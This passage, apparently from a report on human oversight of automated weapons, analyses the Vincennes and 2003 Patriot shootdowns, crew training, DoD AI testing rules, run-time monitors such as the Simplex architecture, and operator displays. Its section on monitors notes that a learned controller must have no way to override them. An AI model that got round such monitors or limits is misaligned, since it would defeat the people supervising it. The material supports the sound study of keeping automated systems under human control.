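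He also describes a possible trap in the software. The airliner's track number was first 4474, and Aegis may have automatically changed it to 4131 to match a number from the nearby USS Sides. When someone on the Vincennes asked about 4474, the computer had given that number to an American aircraft that really was descending, to land on a carrier far away. The investigators concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred because two aircraft had not shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out one aircraft inheriting the other's old number. Their timeline records an operator selecting 4474 about two minutes before the launch and finding an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, though it doesn't show that the false reports of a descent came from that aircraft's track.

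The two readings conflict less than they appear to. The investigators found that Aegis had "functioned as designed", and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. This supports the Georgetown view that the machine's information was better than the crew's. But Aegis was designed without an altitude display on the large screen the captain was using, and the investigators recommended adding an option for one. They also asked the Navy to look into a range gate that would follow the selected track. These recommendations support Ding, although the report doesn't cover how the faults got into the system.

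Knowing the correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted it would have, since an unidentified aircraft was still closing on the ship and ignoring warnings. But General George Crist, whose command had ordered the investigation, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Two men on the Sides, which was not fighting the gunboats, recalled recognising the aircraft as a flight carrying pilgrims. If they remembered correctly, people with less to deal with that morning could identify the aircraft correctly.

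Algorithm aversion is a poor name for what happened on the Vincennes, because nobody aboard is known to have looked at the altitude readout, considered whether Aegis might be wrong, and decided to disregard it. The air-defence officer needed a reason to look at the readout, whereas an officer who distrusts a readout needs evidence that it is reliable.

The Georgetown paper still draws a useful contrast between the Navy, which taught Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement, and the Army, whose Patriot crews trusted wrong labels in 2003. Its evidence for the Navy includes a training manual warning that the identification equipment might well be faulty. But the manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it cannot show what that ship's crew had learned.

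## Crews, training and command: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The captain of the Vincennes had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide whether to fire. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 had less than ten seconds, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for making sure that soldiers can use the equipment it buys.) In ten seconds a crew can do little more than act on what it already believes about the machine, and the Patriot crews had learned those beliefs from their trainers and commanders.

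### The Tornado

The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the crew believed they were the target. The aircraft did not answer the coded radio query, and the rules of engagement allowed a battery to defend itself. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

It is not certain which mode the battery was in. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved an engagement against a misidentified track. They presumably mean the Tornado shootdown, since the batteries in the later F/A-18 shootdown were in automatic mode. If so, the system waited for human approval, as it was supposed to, but requiring approval did not prevent the shootdown.

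Two days later, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews. Kahn and colleagues list another friendly-fire incident, in which someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. This was probably the same encounter from the pilot's point of view.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, some units wanted to keep the speed of automatic mode without letting it fire unchecked, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still find and rank targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

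An order to bring a launcher to ready normally only prepares it to fire. Because of this safeguard, carrying out that order with the battery in automatic mode and a hostile track on the screen triggered a launch.

The following week, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director, the officer who coordinated the batteries from battalion level, ordered the launchers to ready, and the first available one fired. Its missile was designed to destroy a target by hitting it, using its own seeker for the final approach. With no ballistic missile in the air, the seeker detected a U.S. Navy F/A-18, and the missile hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

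Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit. This bears on the Army board's view that the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the Patriot missile in flight, because anyone who still thought the target was a ballistic missile had no reason to do so.

### Two in eleven

Of the 11 American Patriot engagements during the invasion, nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two, or 18 percent, shot down friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Major General Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked for an inquiry because he considered that rate unacceptable.

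Eleven engagements are too few to establish a rate. If each carried the same independent risk, two friendly shootdowns in 11 would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The rate can also be calculated per flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. That figure would help a pilot decide whether to fly near a battery, but a crew deciding whether to believe a label needs something closer to the rate per engagement, and by that measure Patriot had done badly.

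### Three accounts of the cause

The full reports of the Army's board of inquiry and the Defense Science Board are secret, though the Defense Science Board published a summary in 2005. The public knows the Army board's views mainly through sentences that Hawley has quoted, and he naturally quotes those that bear on his own subject.

The Army board criticised training most harshly. It objected to "rote drills" that left little room for judgement, and found Patriot too deadly to give to crews trained to "such a limited standard". It also accused Patriot's developers and users of a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

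The Defense Science Board gave more weight to equipment and the links between parts of the force. It found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators had learned to trust the software, but also that the systems meant to identify coalition aircraft as friendly "performed very poorly". Exercises had already exposed this problem, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries could not combine their own radar data with data from other sensors, which left a battery "very much alone". The board suggested changes to software, displays and training, as well as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

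Hawley accepts most of this but looks further back, to decisions made years before the war.

These accounts are compatible but lead to different remedies, and I think each shootdown calls for a different one. A working identification reply would probably have saved the Tornado. A better-trained crew might also have saved it, but even an expert can check very little in less than ten seconds. Identification equipment could not have helped the F/A-18 in the same way, because the battery was shooting at a false track produced by interference. Such a track gives no identification reply, and neither does a real missile. An officer who knew what "ready" would do in automatic mode could have saved that pilot, as could a console on which "ready" could not cause the battery to fire.

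Raytheon, which builds Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board had confirmed the system performed as designed. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the design was sound. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, thought operators could have more say in the decision without adding much time to it. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation worried that a strong reaction to the accidents would slow future operations, and said that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in the same campaign. His estimate is speculative, but nine successful intercepts are a real benefit, and any remedy that made crews hesitate over genuine missiles would put some of that benefit at risk.

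### The Patriot Vigilance project

Vane's request led to the Patriot Vigilance project. He wanted to know how his branch had got into a position where such accidents were almost inevitable, rather than to see the final minutes reconstructed again. Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, watching crews train and operate, and interviewing people around Fort Bliss in Texas, where the Army trained its air-defence soldiers.

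The team's causal model begins with what they called undisciplined automation. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. Nobody had worked out exactly what the rest consisted of, whether people could do it, or how to train them for it.

A failure to share test results also contributed to the shootdowns. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers looked for technical fixes, such as more artificial intelligence, but the information did not reach the training courses, tactics and standing procedures. Everyone assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, and nobody tested whether they could.

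After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, its crews learned from the culture around them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training by drill reinforced this, because crews that were good at the routines thought they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, both in the battery's control station and at battalion level. Hawley argues that these conditions had left crews prone to automation bias by the time the war began.

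The model is persuasive as a history of how a bad habit formed, and it usefully looks beyond the people who pressed the buttons. It is weaker as a causal claim, because the team knew the outcome when it began and Hawley had been predicting trouble since 1992. Crews from the same culture, with the same training, also carried out the nine correct engagements, and nobody compared them with crews who had been taught to doubt the machine. So the model cannot show how much any one link contributed, or whether repairing one would have been enough.

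Hawley also criticizes his own profession. When an Army official asked how 20 years of MANPRINT work had missed these problems, he went back through the old assessments. He found that they dealt largely with matters such as controls, displays and symbols, even as upgrades turned the operators into supervisors of an automatic process. When the assessments found problems with human performance, reviewers usually dismissed them as training issues to fix later, and mostly nobody fixed them.

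The project recommended rethinking what operators do and who commands them, and developing more expert crews. Both recommendations depended on a clearer idea of human control than the Army had. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) supplied one, defining "positive human control" as a decision to shoot or hold fire that rests on conscious problem solving rather than merely on going along with the system's recommendation. Pressing the engage button does not by itself show this kind of control, so an evaluator would have to find out what the operator considered before pressing it.

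### Drills and hard cases

Drills suit tasks whose steps always come in the same order, such as setting up a launcher. The Army had been teaching the air battle in much the same way, although the right next step in an air battle depends on what is happening.

Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, divide the necessary skill into two stages. Routine expertise means reliably handling ordinary situations, where things are what they appear to be. Adaptive expertise means noticing that a situation is not ordinary and working out what to do. Because the second stage depends on the first, they would keep basic practice.

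Their reasoning draws on the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experts decide under pressure. Experts usually match cues in the situation to a pattern they have met before, which suggests an action, and then quickly imagine how that action would turn out, rather than listing and comparing options. This is fast enough for an air battle, but it works only if the pattern is familiar. A crew that never saw a false "missile" label in training has learned only one pattern for that label, and it leads to a launch.

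Crews learn new patterns from hard cases. For example, a trainer might show a track that the computer classifies as a ballistic missile but that no other unit can see, or one that first appears near a friendly airfield. The crew has to decide under time pressure, and an expert then explains why the decision was good or bad. Hawley and his colleagues call this deliberate practice. Much of the unit training they watched was closer to free play, in which crews ran through a scenario without close supervision or useful feedback.

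The Defense Science Board likewise wanted training with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares agree, but they warn against simply adding the events of 2003 to the syllabus. Those events were two examples of many possible anomalies, and trainees who assume they are the only ones will be unprepared for the next. After about three uses with the same group, trainees also recognise a scenario and start to game the exercise, so a unit needs a steady supply of new scenarios and somebody with enough experience to write them.

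### Certified and qualified

The Army certifies Patriot crews through a series of "gunnery tables", numbered from I to XII. In the battalion that Hawley and Mares describe, a soldier had to complete the basic tables within 90 days of arriving, reach Table VIII (the entry standard for a crew) within 180 days, and reach Table XII within 270. The simulated air battles became more intense at each stage.

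Experienced people told the researchers that Table VIII was really a "learners permit". It showed that a crew could cope when the picture was clear. It was also the "limited standard" that the Army board had objected to.

Hawley and Mares compare these deadlines with the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's rule that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. They also give two comparisons from similar jobs.

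| Standard | Time allowed or required |
|---|---|
| U.S. Patriot crew, Table VIII | 180 days after arrival in the unit |
| U.S. Patriot crew, Table XII | 270 days after arrival in the unit |
| Norman's entry-level expert | 5,000 hours, about two years |
| U.S. en route air traffic controller, full certification | 28 to 40 months from the start of training |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer, full certification | At least 31 months of training and unit experience |

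At Norman's rate, a soldier who did nothing but practise for 270 days would accumulate about 1,850 hours, a little over a third of the total. School training before arrival also counts, which narrows the gap somewhat, but soldiers in a busy unit spend many of their hours on other things.

I would not put much weight on the figure of 5,000. Norman meant it for complex activities in general, other researchers say 10,000, and the number depends on how one defines an expert. The Israeli comparison is more useful because it concerns the same weapon. It shows that another force thought the job needed more than two and a half years of preparation. But Hawley and Mares give no error rates for either army, so we can't tell from the comparison whether Israeli crews made fewer mistakes.

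Longer training is of little use if people then leave. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Patriot units as very turbulent. Two wars caused some of the turnover, but a good deal came from the Army's normal personnel system, which seldom kept people in one position long enough to become good at it.

Teamwork training may reduce the effect. Airlines developed crew resource management to teach people in a cockpit to share information, back each other up and manage their workload. Army aviation found that similar training worked as well as keeping the same aircrews together. Hawley and Mares suggest adapting it for missile crews where stable crews are impossible, in addition to strong individual training. Nobody has shown that the aircrew result applies to Patriot crews, but the training is one of the few remedies a battalion could adopt without changing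 the personnel system.

### What the Army changed

The clearest technical fix was a control called Weapon Safe, which had the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, but without the drawback. It requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, so an order to prepare can no longer launch a missile by accident. This addresses the error behind the F/A-18 shootdown. It would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown if, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, a person approved that shot.

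The Army also tried involving more people in the decision to fire. Its planners had begun to accept that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement alone, so they designed a fire coordination centre for the battalion command post, modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser. The centre would take over the decision to fire if the Army could first show that more people would understand the air picture better and could still decide in time.

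The Army tested the idea in 2006, together with software meant to correct the faults of 2003. Fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, in Hawley's words. But the crews had not reached the required standard before the test, so nobody could tell whether the software, the new centre or the crews had failed. Test staff made matters worse by rewriting events to suit what the crews could manage. Even so, the Army's evaluators concluded that the new version required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. The request to release the software mostly left out the problems with human performance.

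Four or five years later, after another operational test, the Pentagon's director of testing reached almost the same conclusion about how much expertise Patriot required.

One reason for the repetition is that the Army had a procedure for correcting Patriot's software but none for correcting its crews' training. When a test reveals a fault in the equipment, the programme manager must produce a "get well" plan, and evaluators follow its progress. Evaluators can also report faults in training to the commands responsible, but those commands do not have to reply.

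Hawley's team worked with the air-defence school to build a course around deliberate practice, with experienced operators as instructors, and demonstrated it with soldiers from a working Patriot unit. The results were positive. Units could afterwards buy the additional training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. Expert instructors are harder to obtain than simulators, particularly when the personnel system keeps moving experts to other posts.

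By 2017, Hawley saw real progress in the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. The Army had added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch, and its training now included incidents like those of 2003. But courses were not substantially longer, most of the changes were additions to an old curriculum, and crews still did not stay in their posts long enough to become truly proficient. The Army had not adopted the new approaches that researchers had recommended.

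There is little public evidence about what has happened since. The Army-sponsored study by Drzymala and colleagues shows that in 2019 researchers were still looking for better ways to teach Patriot soldiers supervisory control. That suggests the Army still saw a problem, but it doesn't show how well today's crews would do.

### The Navy's way with Aegis

Kahn and colleagues use the Navy's Aegis ships to show that armed services can operate similar technology quite differently. Both Aegis and Patriot can identify a track and fire at it with no human action, and both let a person stop the engagement.

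Aegis divides its automatic behaviour into "doctrines" that a crew can activate. One sends identification queries within a chosen area, another assigns identities by location, speed, course and the reply to a query, and a third removes tracks that look like clutter. Sailors can use these three singly or together. A fourth picks out threats and alerts people to engage them manually. Only Auto-Special fires automatically, at threats that meet set conditions, unless someone intervenes. The crew therefore makes more than one decision about how much to hand over to the system. Kahn and colleagues do not say who writes or approves the conditions for firing, although much depends on that person's judgement.

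The larger difference between Aegis and Patriot is in people and habits. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Patriot has two people at the screens. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, while the Navy taught its crews that learning the system never ends.

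Some of that Navy training is less reassuring. The 1991 manual that warns of faulty identification equipment also tells crews what to do when a contact does not answer. The ship should get as many aircraft as possible to look at it, but if time is short, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that rule would have treated the Tornado as an enemy. Even sailors who are thoroughly sceptical of a machine can make a fatal mistake if the procedure for a doubtful case is to shoot.

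After its own failure with the Vincennes, the Navy spent more than ten years researching decisions under stress. According to Hawley and Mares, it concluded that good decisions depend on situation awareness, which depends on expertise, and that ships must train whole teams to adapt as well as individuals to operate equipment. The Army's advisers reached nearly the same conclusions after 2003, when the Navy's were already available.

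The comparison lacks error rates because Kahn and colleagues do not count how often Aegis crews faced a doubtful track or how often they misjudged one. Part of the Navy's advantage may also come from having more space, since a cruiser has room for a large team and a Patriot shelter does not.

### The Gettysburg

In December 2024, a month after the Georgetown study appeared, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The aircraft belonged to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was there to protect. Both aviators ejected and survived.

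The Navy published its investigation a year later. It found that people on the cruiser had misidentified friendly aircraft and wrongly decided to fire. It blamed three weaknesses: the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the carrier's group, the group lacked cohesion, and the captain had not received "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when they think a superior is making a mistake.

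Each of these is a weakness in what was supposed to distinguish the Navy. A larger team improves a decision only if its members know something the captain doesn't and make him listen. The officer on the Vincennes who suggested that the aircraft was a commercial airliner did not get the captain to listen. More than 36 years later, after all the research on team training, the same kind of failure destroyed another aircraft.

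The shootdown is a reason not to assume that the Navy's practice has solved the Army's problem, though one case does not prove that the Navy's approach is no better. American ships had by then spent more than a year defending against Houthi missiles and drones, and a fair comparison would also count the correct decisions. The Navy's advantage depends on people having trained together recently, and a service can lose that even if its manuals stay the same.

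### High reliability and normal accidents

Hawley draws on two schools of thought about organisations that run dangerous technology, and they pull in different directions.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will fail however careful people are, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and events follow one another too fast for anyone to step in. He called these accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. Hawley thinks operator mistakes like those of 2003 belong in this category.

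Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected*, studied organisations that seem to escape this fate, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. They call these high-reliability organisations. Their members treat small errors as warnings, distrust simple explanations, and let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank. Hawley calls this attitude "intelligent wariness", and says that Patriot units lacked it in 2003 and still did in 2017.

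A missile battery following the Weick and Sutcliffe approach would report every near miss, including the close calls with the automatic mode that soldiers described after the 1991 war. It would review each exercise honestly, use instructors who had recently done the job, and keep crews together. Junior operators would be expected to speak up if they doubted a label, and commanders to stop and listen if there was time.

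Followers of Perrow would change the system rather than the crew. They would give friendly aircraft corridors away from the battery, remove automatic functions that the mission does not need, and add a deliberate pause between preparing a launcher and firing it. If none of this was possible and the likely accident was bad enough, they would not use the system there.

The F/A-18 shootdown supports Perrow on an important point, that every precaution added to a complicated system is one more part that can interact with the others. The launchers were on standby because people had learned from the Tornado shootdown to be wary and wanted a second look, as Weick and Sutcliffe would recommend. But this safeguard interacted with the automatic mode in a way the tactical director did not foresee, or forgot, and it contributed to the second accident.

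There is also reason to doubt that a missile battery can become a high-reliability organisation the way a flight deck can. A carrier launches and recovers aircraft day after day, so its crew constantly sees small errors and can correct them. American Patriot units fired only 11 times in the whole invasion. Patriot crews have to learn about their own mistakes almost entirely from simulation, which contains only the mistakes that somebody thought of. The Gettysburg shows a further limit. She was escorting a carrier, whose flight deck is the standard example of high reliability, but the deck crew's habits did not protect the aircraft that flew from it.

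In practice the Army has used Perrow's remedy where it could. Crews now engage aircraft by hand, which is slower but removes one possible cause of disaster. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for that, so the defence against them still depends on a crew that knows the system well enough to doubt it at the right moment. Hawley admits that this is hard to sustain. Several of the organisations that manage it have had to build subcultures that conflict with the larger institutions they belong to. A Patriot commander who wanted to keep the same crew together for three years, for example, would soon be in dispute with the Army's personnel office.

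## Engineering that keeps supervision possible

Engineers can build a system that a less practised crew has some chance of supervising, even though they cannot keep a Patriot crew together for three years. They can keep testing the system after units receive it, set limits that hold while it runs, let operators adjust an engagement without switching the automation off, and design displays that show what the machine is doing and why. These measures work better if users can tell developers what goes wrong, which American weapons programmes have often made difficult.

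### Testing that continues in service

Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change a design, and mostly checks the design against its specification. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of ordinary troops in realistic conditions. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets the rules for operational testing of systems that use AI. It requires testers to keep up with changes to the model and to continue testing for as long as the system is in service.

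Much of the manual concerns data. Developers fit a model to a training set, tune it on a validation set and share a test set with the testers. The testers also keep a fourth set, which the developers never see. It shares no examples with the other three, and it must include situations unlike the training data and some erroneous inputs. Testers need this set to tell whether a model has learned to recognise missiles in general or only those in the developers' data.

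The proportions of different cases in a test set matter as well as their variety. One of the manual's measures is precision, the share of a model's positive labels that are correct. Suppose again that a computer mistakes one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, and that it recognises every real missile. On a test set with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, its precision would be 99.99 percent. Over Iraq in 2003, where friendly sorties vastly outnumbered missile attacks, it would have been 69 percent, which is the figure a crew there would have needed. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, similarly warns that technical measures of an AI system may not reflect its performance in operations.

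The manual also requires trials of people and machine together. Testers must measure how often the system does something it was not meant to do, how well users can predict its actions, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. The last measurement comes closest to testing supervision, and it requires events the crew does not expect.

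Crews in real trials tend to know when a test event is coming. In the Aegis sea trials, according to *Machine Failing*, aircraft leaving the immediate test area tipped off crews that an attack was about to begin. Departing from the script costs money, complicates range safety and makes crews harder to compare. Simulation reduces the cost by connecting a real crew and console to simulated aircraft. Fuzz testing, which feeds software random and unexpected inputs, can also reveal faults that no scenario writer imagined, although it is better at finding software crashes than plausible but wrong labels.

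After any update, the old test results may no longer apply. Training a model twice on the same data can produce different behaviour, and compressing the model to fit a smaller computer may change its behaviour again. The manual therefore tells programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. It also tells testers to help detect drift, which occurs when data in the field moves away from the training data.

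Differential testing is a useful shortcut in which engineers run two versions of a system on the same inputs and examine where the outputs differ. If an old and a new model label 100,000 recorded tracks and disagree about 40 of them, analysts can look at all 40 in a day or two. The method will not find an error that both versions make, and the recordings may be too old to represent the current enemy.

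Crews cannot repeat the whole exercise after every update. At 20 simulated engagements a day, a crew would need more than four years to complete the 30,000 trials needed to establish a very low error rate. Automated tests therefore have to establish error rates, and crew trials concentrate on whether people notice the remaining errors.

The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, until the procedures for testing them mature. Its rules therefore don't yet cover some of the newest systems. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a presentation prepared for the Pentagon's developmental testers, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) urged them to stop thinking of testing as a single event.

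### Half the staff

The armed services' own agencies plan and carry out operational tests. A small Pentagon office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees their work on major programmes. The office issued the AI manual less than six months before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by half.

Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut the Pentagon's testing office from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He argued that some of its functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year. The office also lost the support of outside analysts when the Institute for Defense Analyses received a notice ending all its tasks for the office, according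 to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

Congress asked GAO, its audit agency, to examine the result. GAO reported in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office had also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, for several reasons. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office, one of the programmes dropped was the aircraft the Army is developing to replace some of its Black Hawk helicopters.

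GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also discusses whether the department should build its own store of digital test data rather than rely on one that the Institute manages. Keeping this data matters because testers can compare a new version of a system with an old one only if they still have the old results.

Following the manual requires more tests, done more often and by people with rarer skills, but the office that can insist on these tests now has fewer staff because of the cuts. The services' agencies can still test well without close Pentagon supervision. GAO does not blame the cuts for any faulty weapon, and it is too early to do so.

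### Limits that hold while the system runs

No amount of testing will remove every fault, so engineers also limit what a fault can do. Commanders can restrict a system to a certain area, period or kind of target, as Boardman and McNeish recommend where live supervision is impossible. A separate component called a run-time monitor enforces these limits by tracking the system in operation and restricting or stopping it when it exceeds them.

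The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential design known as the Simplex architecture. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but cannot be fully verified with a simple, less capable one that engineers can check thoroughly. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A short decision rule switches control to the simple one before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover it.

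Suppose a learned model steers a drone that must not leave a marked area. The monitor measures the distance to the boundary, d, and the drone's speed towards it, v. Engineers supply the longest delay before the brakes take effect, t, the deceleration that braking can achieve, a, and the largest likely error in the measured distance, e. The monitor gives control to a simple autopilot, which brakes and turns back, as soon as

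d ≤ vt + v²/(2a) + e

At 30 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a position error of 20 metres, the right-hand side is 15 + 90 + 20 = 125 metres. The learned model can fly the drone without restriction until the drone is 125 metres from the boundary and heading outwards. Nobody has to understand the model to be sure of this limit, because the calculation does not depend on how the model works.

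The assurance depends on three conditions, though. The monitor needs its own reliable source of position data, since an enemy who spoofs a shared satellite receiver would give both controllers a false position. The learned model must have no way to override the monitor. The system also needs a safe fallback. A drone can brake or turn back, but a missile in flight may have no option except to destroy itself, and an air-defence battery cannot safely stop firing during an attack.

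The U.S. Air Force has used a similar arrangement on the F-16 since 2014, with the pilot in the role of the complex controller. A computer predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot has almost no time left to avoid the ground. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had passed out. The system works regardless of why the aircraft is flying at a hill, but it does not prevent collisions with other aircraft, because its designers did not give it that task.

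Every monitor has this limitation. The drone in the example could attack an ambulance in the middle of the marked area without coming near the monitor's limit. A timer that forced a restart after eight hours would have prevented the failure at Dhahran, but nobody had thought to specify one.

Engineers can partly get around this by specifying harmful effects instead of their causes. For example, a rule could require a person's approval before a battery launches more than two missiles in a minute. This would interrupt firing at a burst of false tracks, whatever had produced them. It would also interrupt the defence against a real saturation attack, so a commander would have to relax the rule when one seemed likely.

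Limits on the type of target are weaker than limits on place and time. A clock and a satellite receiver can measure time and position independently of the weapon's classifier. The type of target usually comes from the classifier itself, so the monitor relies on the judgement it is supposed to check and would not have saved the Tornado.

Verdiesen's doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), which the Dutch army supported, argues that people cannot intervene once they have launched an autonomous weapon. She therefore looks for oversight in the planning before a mission and the evaluation after it. Her premise is too general, since a Patriot crew can destroy its own missile in flight. But where the premise holds, run-time limits are the only part of the plan that can restrain the weapon after launch, and the unit learns which limit was missing from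 the evaluation afterwards.

### Controls between on and off

Besides a monitor that acts without them, operators need ways to intervene without stopping the machine. Hawley calls these "decision leverage points" and says that Patriot's automatic mode has few of them. An operator can use the override buttons to stop an engagement with a single target, but cannot tell the computer to require more evidence, to wait, or to treat one part of the sky differently while it goes on defending the rest.

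Commanders tried to create their own leverage point in 2003 by putting the launchers on standby. The designers had not provided for this, so the control that gave commanders a second look also fired the missile at the F/A-18.

A missile-defense battery might use the time before it has to fire to let its crew intervene. Suppose the computer predicts that a missile will hit in 150 seconds. An interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach it, and the commander wants another 30 in reserve for a second shot. The battery can then wait 150 − 40 − 30 = 80 seconds. A mode that used this time, instead of firing at the first opportunity, could show the crew a countdown, accept a veto at any point, and fire at the end if nobody had objected. This mode would be of little use in a saturation attack, when waiting for one missile could delay the response to the next.

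An operator could also apply partial controls based on evidence, such as requiring human approval for any target in the corridor that friendly aircraft use to return, or for any ballistic missile that only one radar can see. The second rule might have helped the F/A-18 because, according to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars that worked close together and tracked the same aircraft could create false missile tracks between them.

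There is little direct evidence that such controls reduce mistakes. The best indirect evidence comes from the 1995 navigation experiment, in which people who kept some part in the decisions recovered better when the automation failed. Ding doubts that more control would have helped much in 2003, because the identification equipment gave operators too little information to act on. He is probably right about the Tornado. The British inquiry, which *Machine Failing* quotes, estimated that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley has put it at less than ten seconds. Even with a minute, the crew had no identification reply to compare with the computer's label.

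Each added control is also another setting that somebody can forget. Hawley says there are few firm rules for dividing work between people and automation, and that developers often have to find the right division by trial and error, with expert operators using a prototype. He adds that specialists like himself give better advice once a prototype exists. A programme that brings in operators only once the design is finished will get that advice too late to use it.

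### Showing what the machine is doing and why

Partial controls are useful only if the operator can tell when to use them. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory divided what a display should show into three levels. The first is the machine's current actions and goals. The second is its reasoning, including the evidence and constraints behind it. The third is its prediction of what will happen next, and how uncertain that prediction is.

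On a Patriot screen, the first level might be a message that the computer is preparing to engage a track as an anti-radiation missile. The second would give the reasons, such as a steep descent, a certain speed and no reply to the identification query. The third would predict when the object will hit the radar and show how often similar tracks have turned out to be aircraft. A crew that sees only the first level can accept or reject the label but can't check the reasons for it.

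In 2016, Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the model on people directing a mixed group of simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent offered two plans and recommended one. Participants completed three blocks of eight missions, one block with the first level of information, one with the first two and one with all three. In each block, three of the agent's eight recommendations were wrong because it did not account for outside information such as the commander's intent.

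Participants performed better as the display revealed more, with no increase in response time or workload. They also trusted the agent more, although it was wrong equally often in every block. The extra trust came with better decisions in this experiment, but it might not elsewhere.

In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school entrance test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers made people more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong, and did not improve the combined performance of people and AI.

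The difference may lie in what the participants knew, though neither experiment tested this directly. Mercado's participants had information the agent had not used, so a display of its reasoning could reveal the omission. Bansal's participants and their AI saw the same text, and a plausible explanation gave people another reason to agree. If this account is right, an explanation will help a Patriot officer who has just heard on the radio that friendly aircraft are returning, and may do harm when the officer has only the computer's data.

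Displays of uncertainty can also mislead. If a screen shows a 90 percent probability for a label, about nine in ten such labels should be correct. Testers can check this, but only for the conditions they test. A brittle model may assign 99 percent to a label for an object unlike anything in its training data, which would give a crew less reason to doubt the label than if the screen showed no figure.

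Overseers with many cases need a display that helps them choose which to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops collected opinions and did not measure how many errors people caught, and a grading error is far less serious than a targeting error. Still, a display that put the most doubtful cases first would at least spare overseers from trying to check everything when they don't have time.

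### The collision of the John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly to port near the Strait of Malacca and struck an oil tanker, the Alnic MC, killing ten sailors. No weapon was involved, but the accident combined a confusing display, a safeguard that people had switched off, and developers who had not consulted users.

The destroyer's crew used touch screens to operate its computerised steering and navigation system. About an hour before the collision, the commanding officer had put the system into backup mode, which allowed sailors at different stations around the ship to take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled the thrust of which propeller. The touch screens gave none of the physical feedback of a mechanical throttle. *Machine Failing* cites the National Transportation Safety Board, which concluded that the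 design had made the operators' errors more likely.

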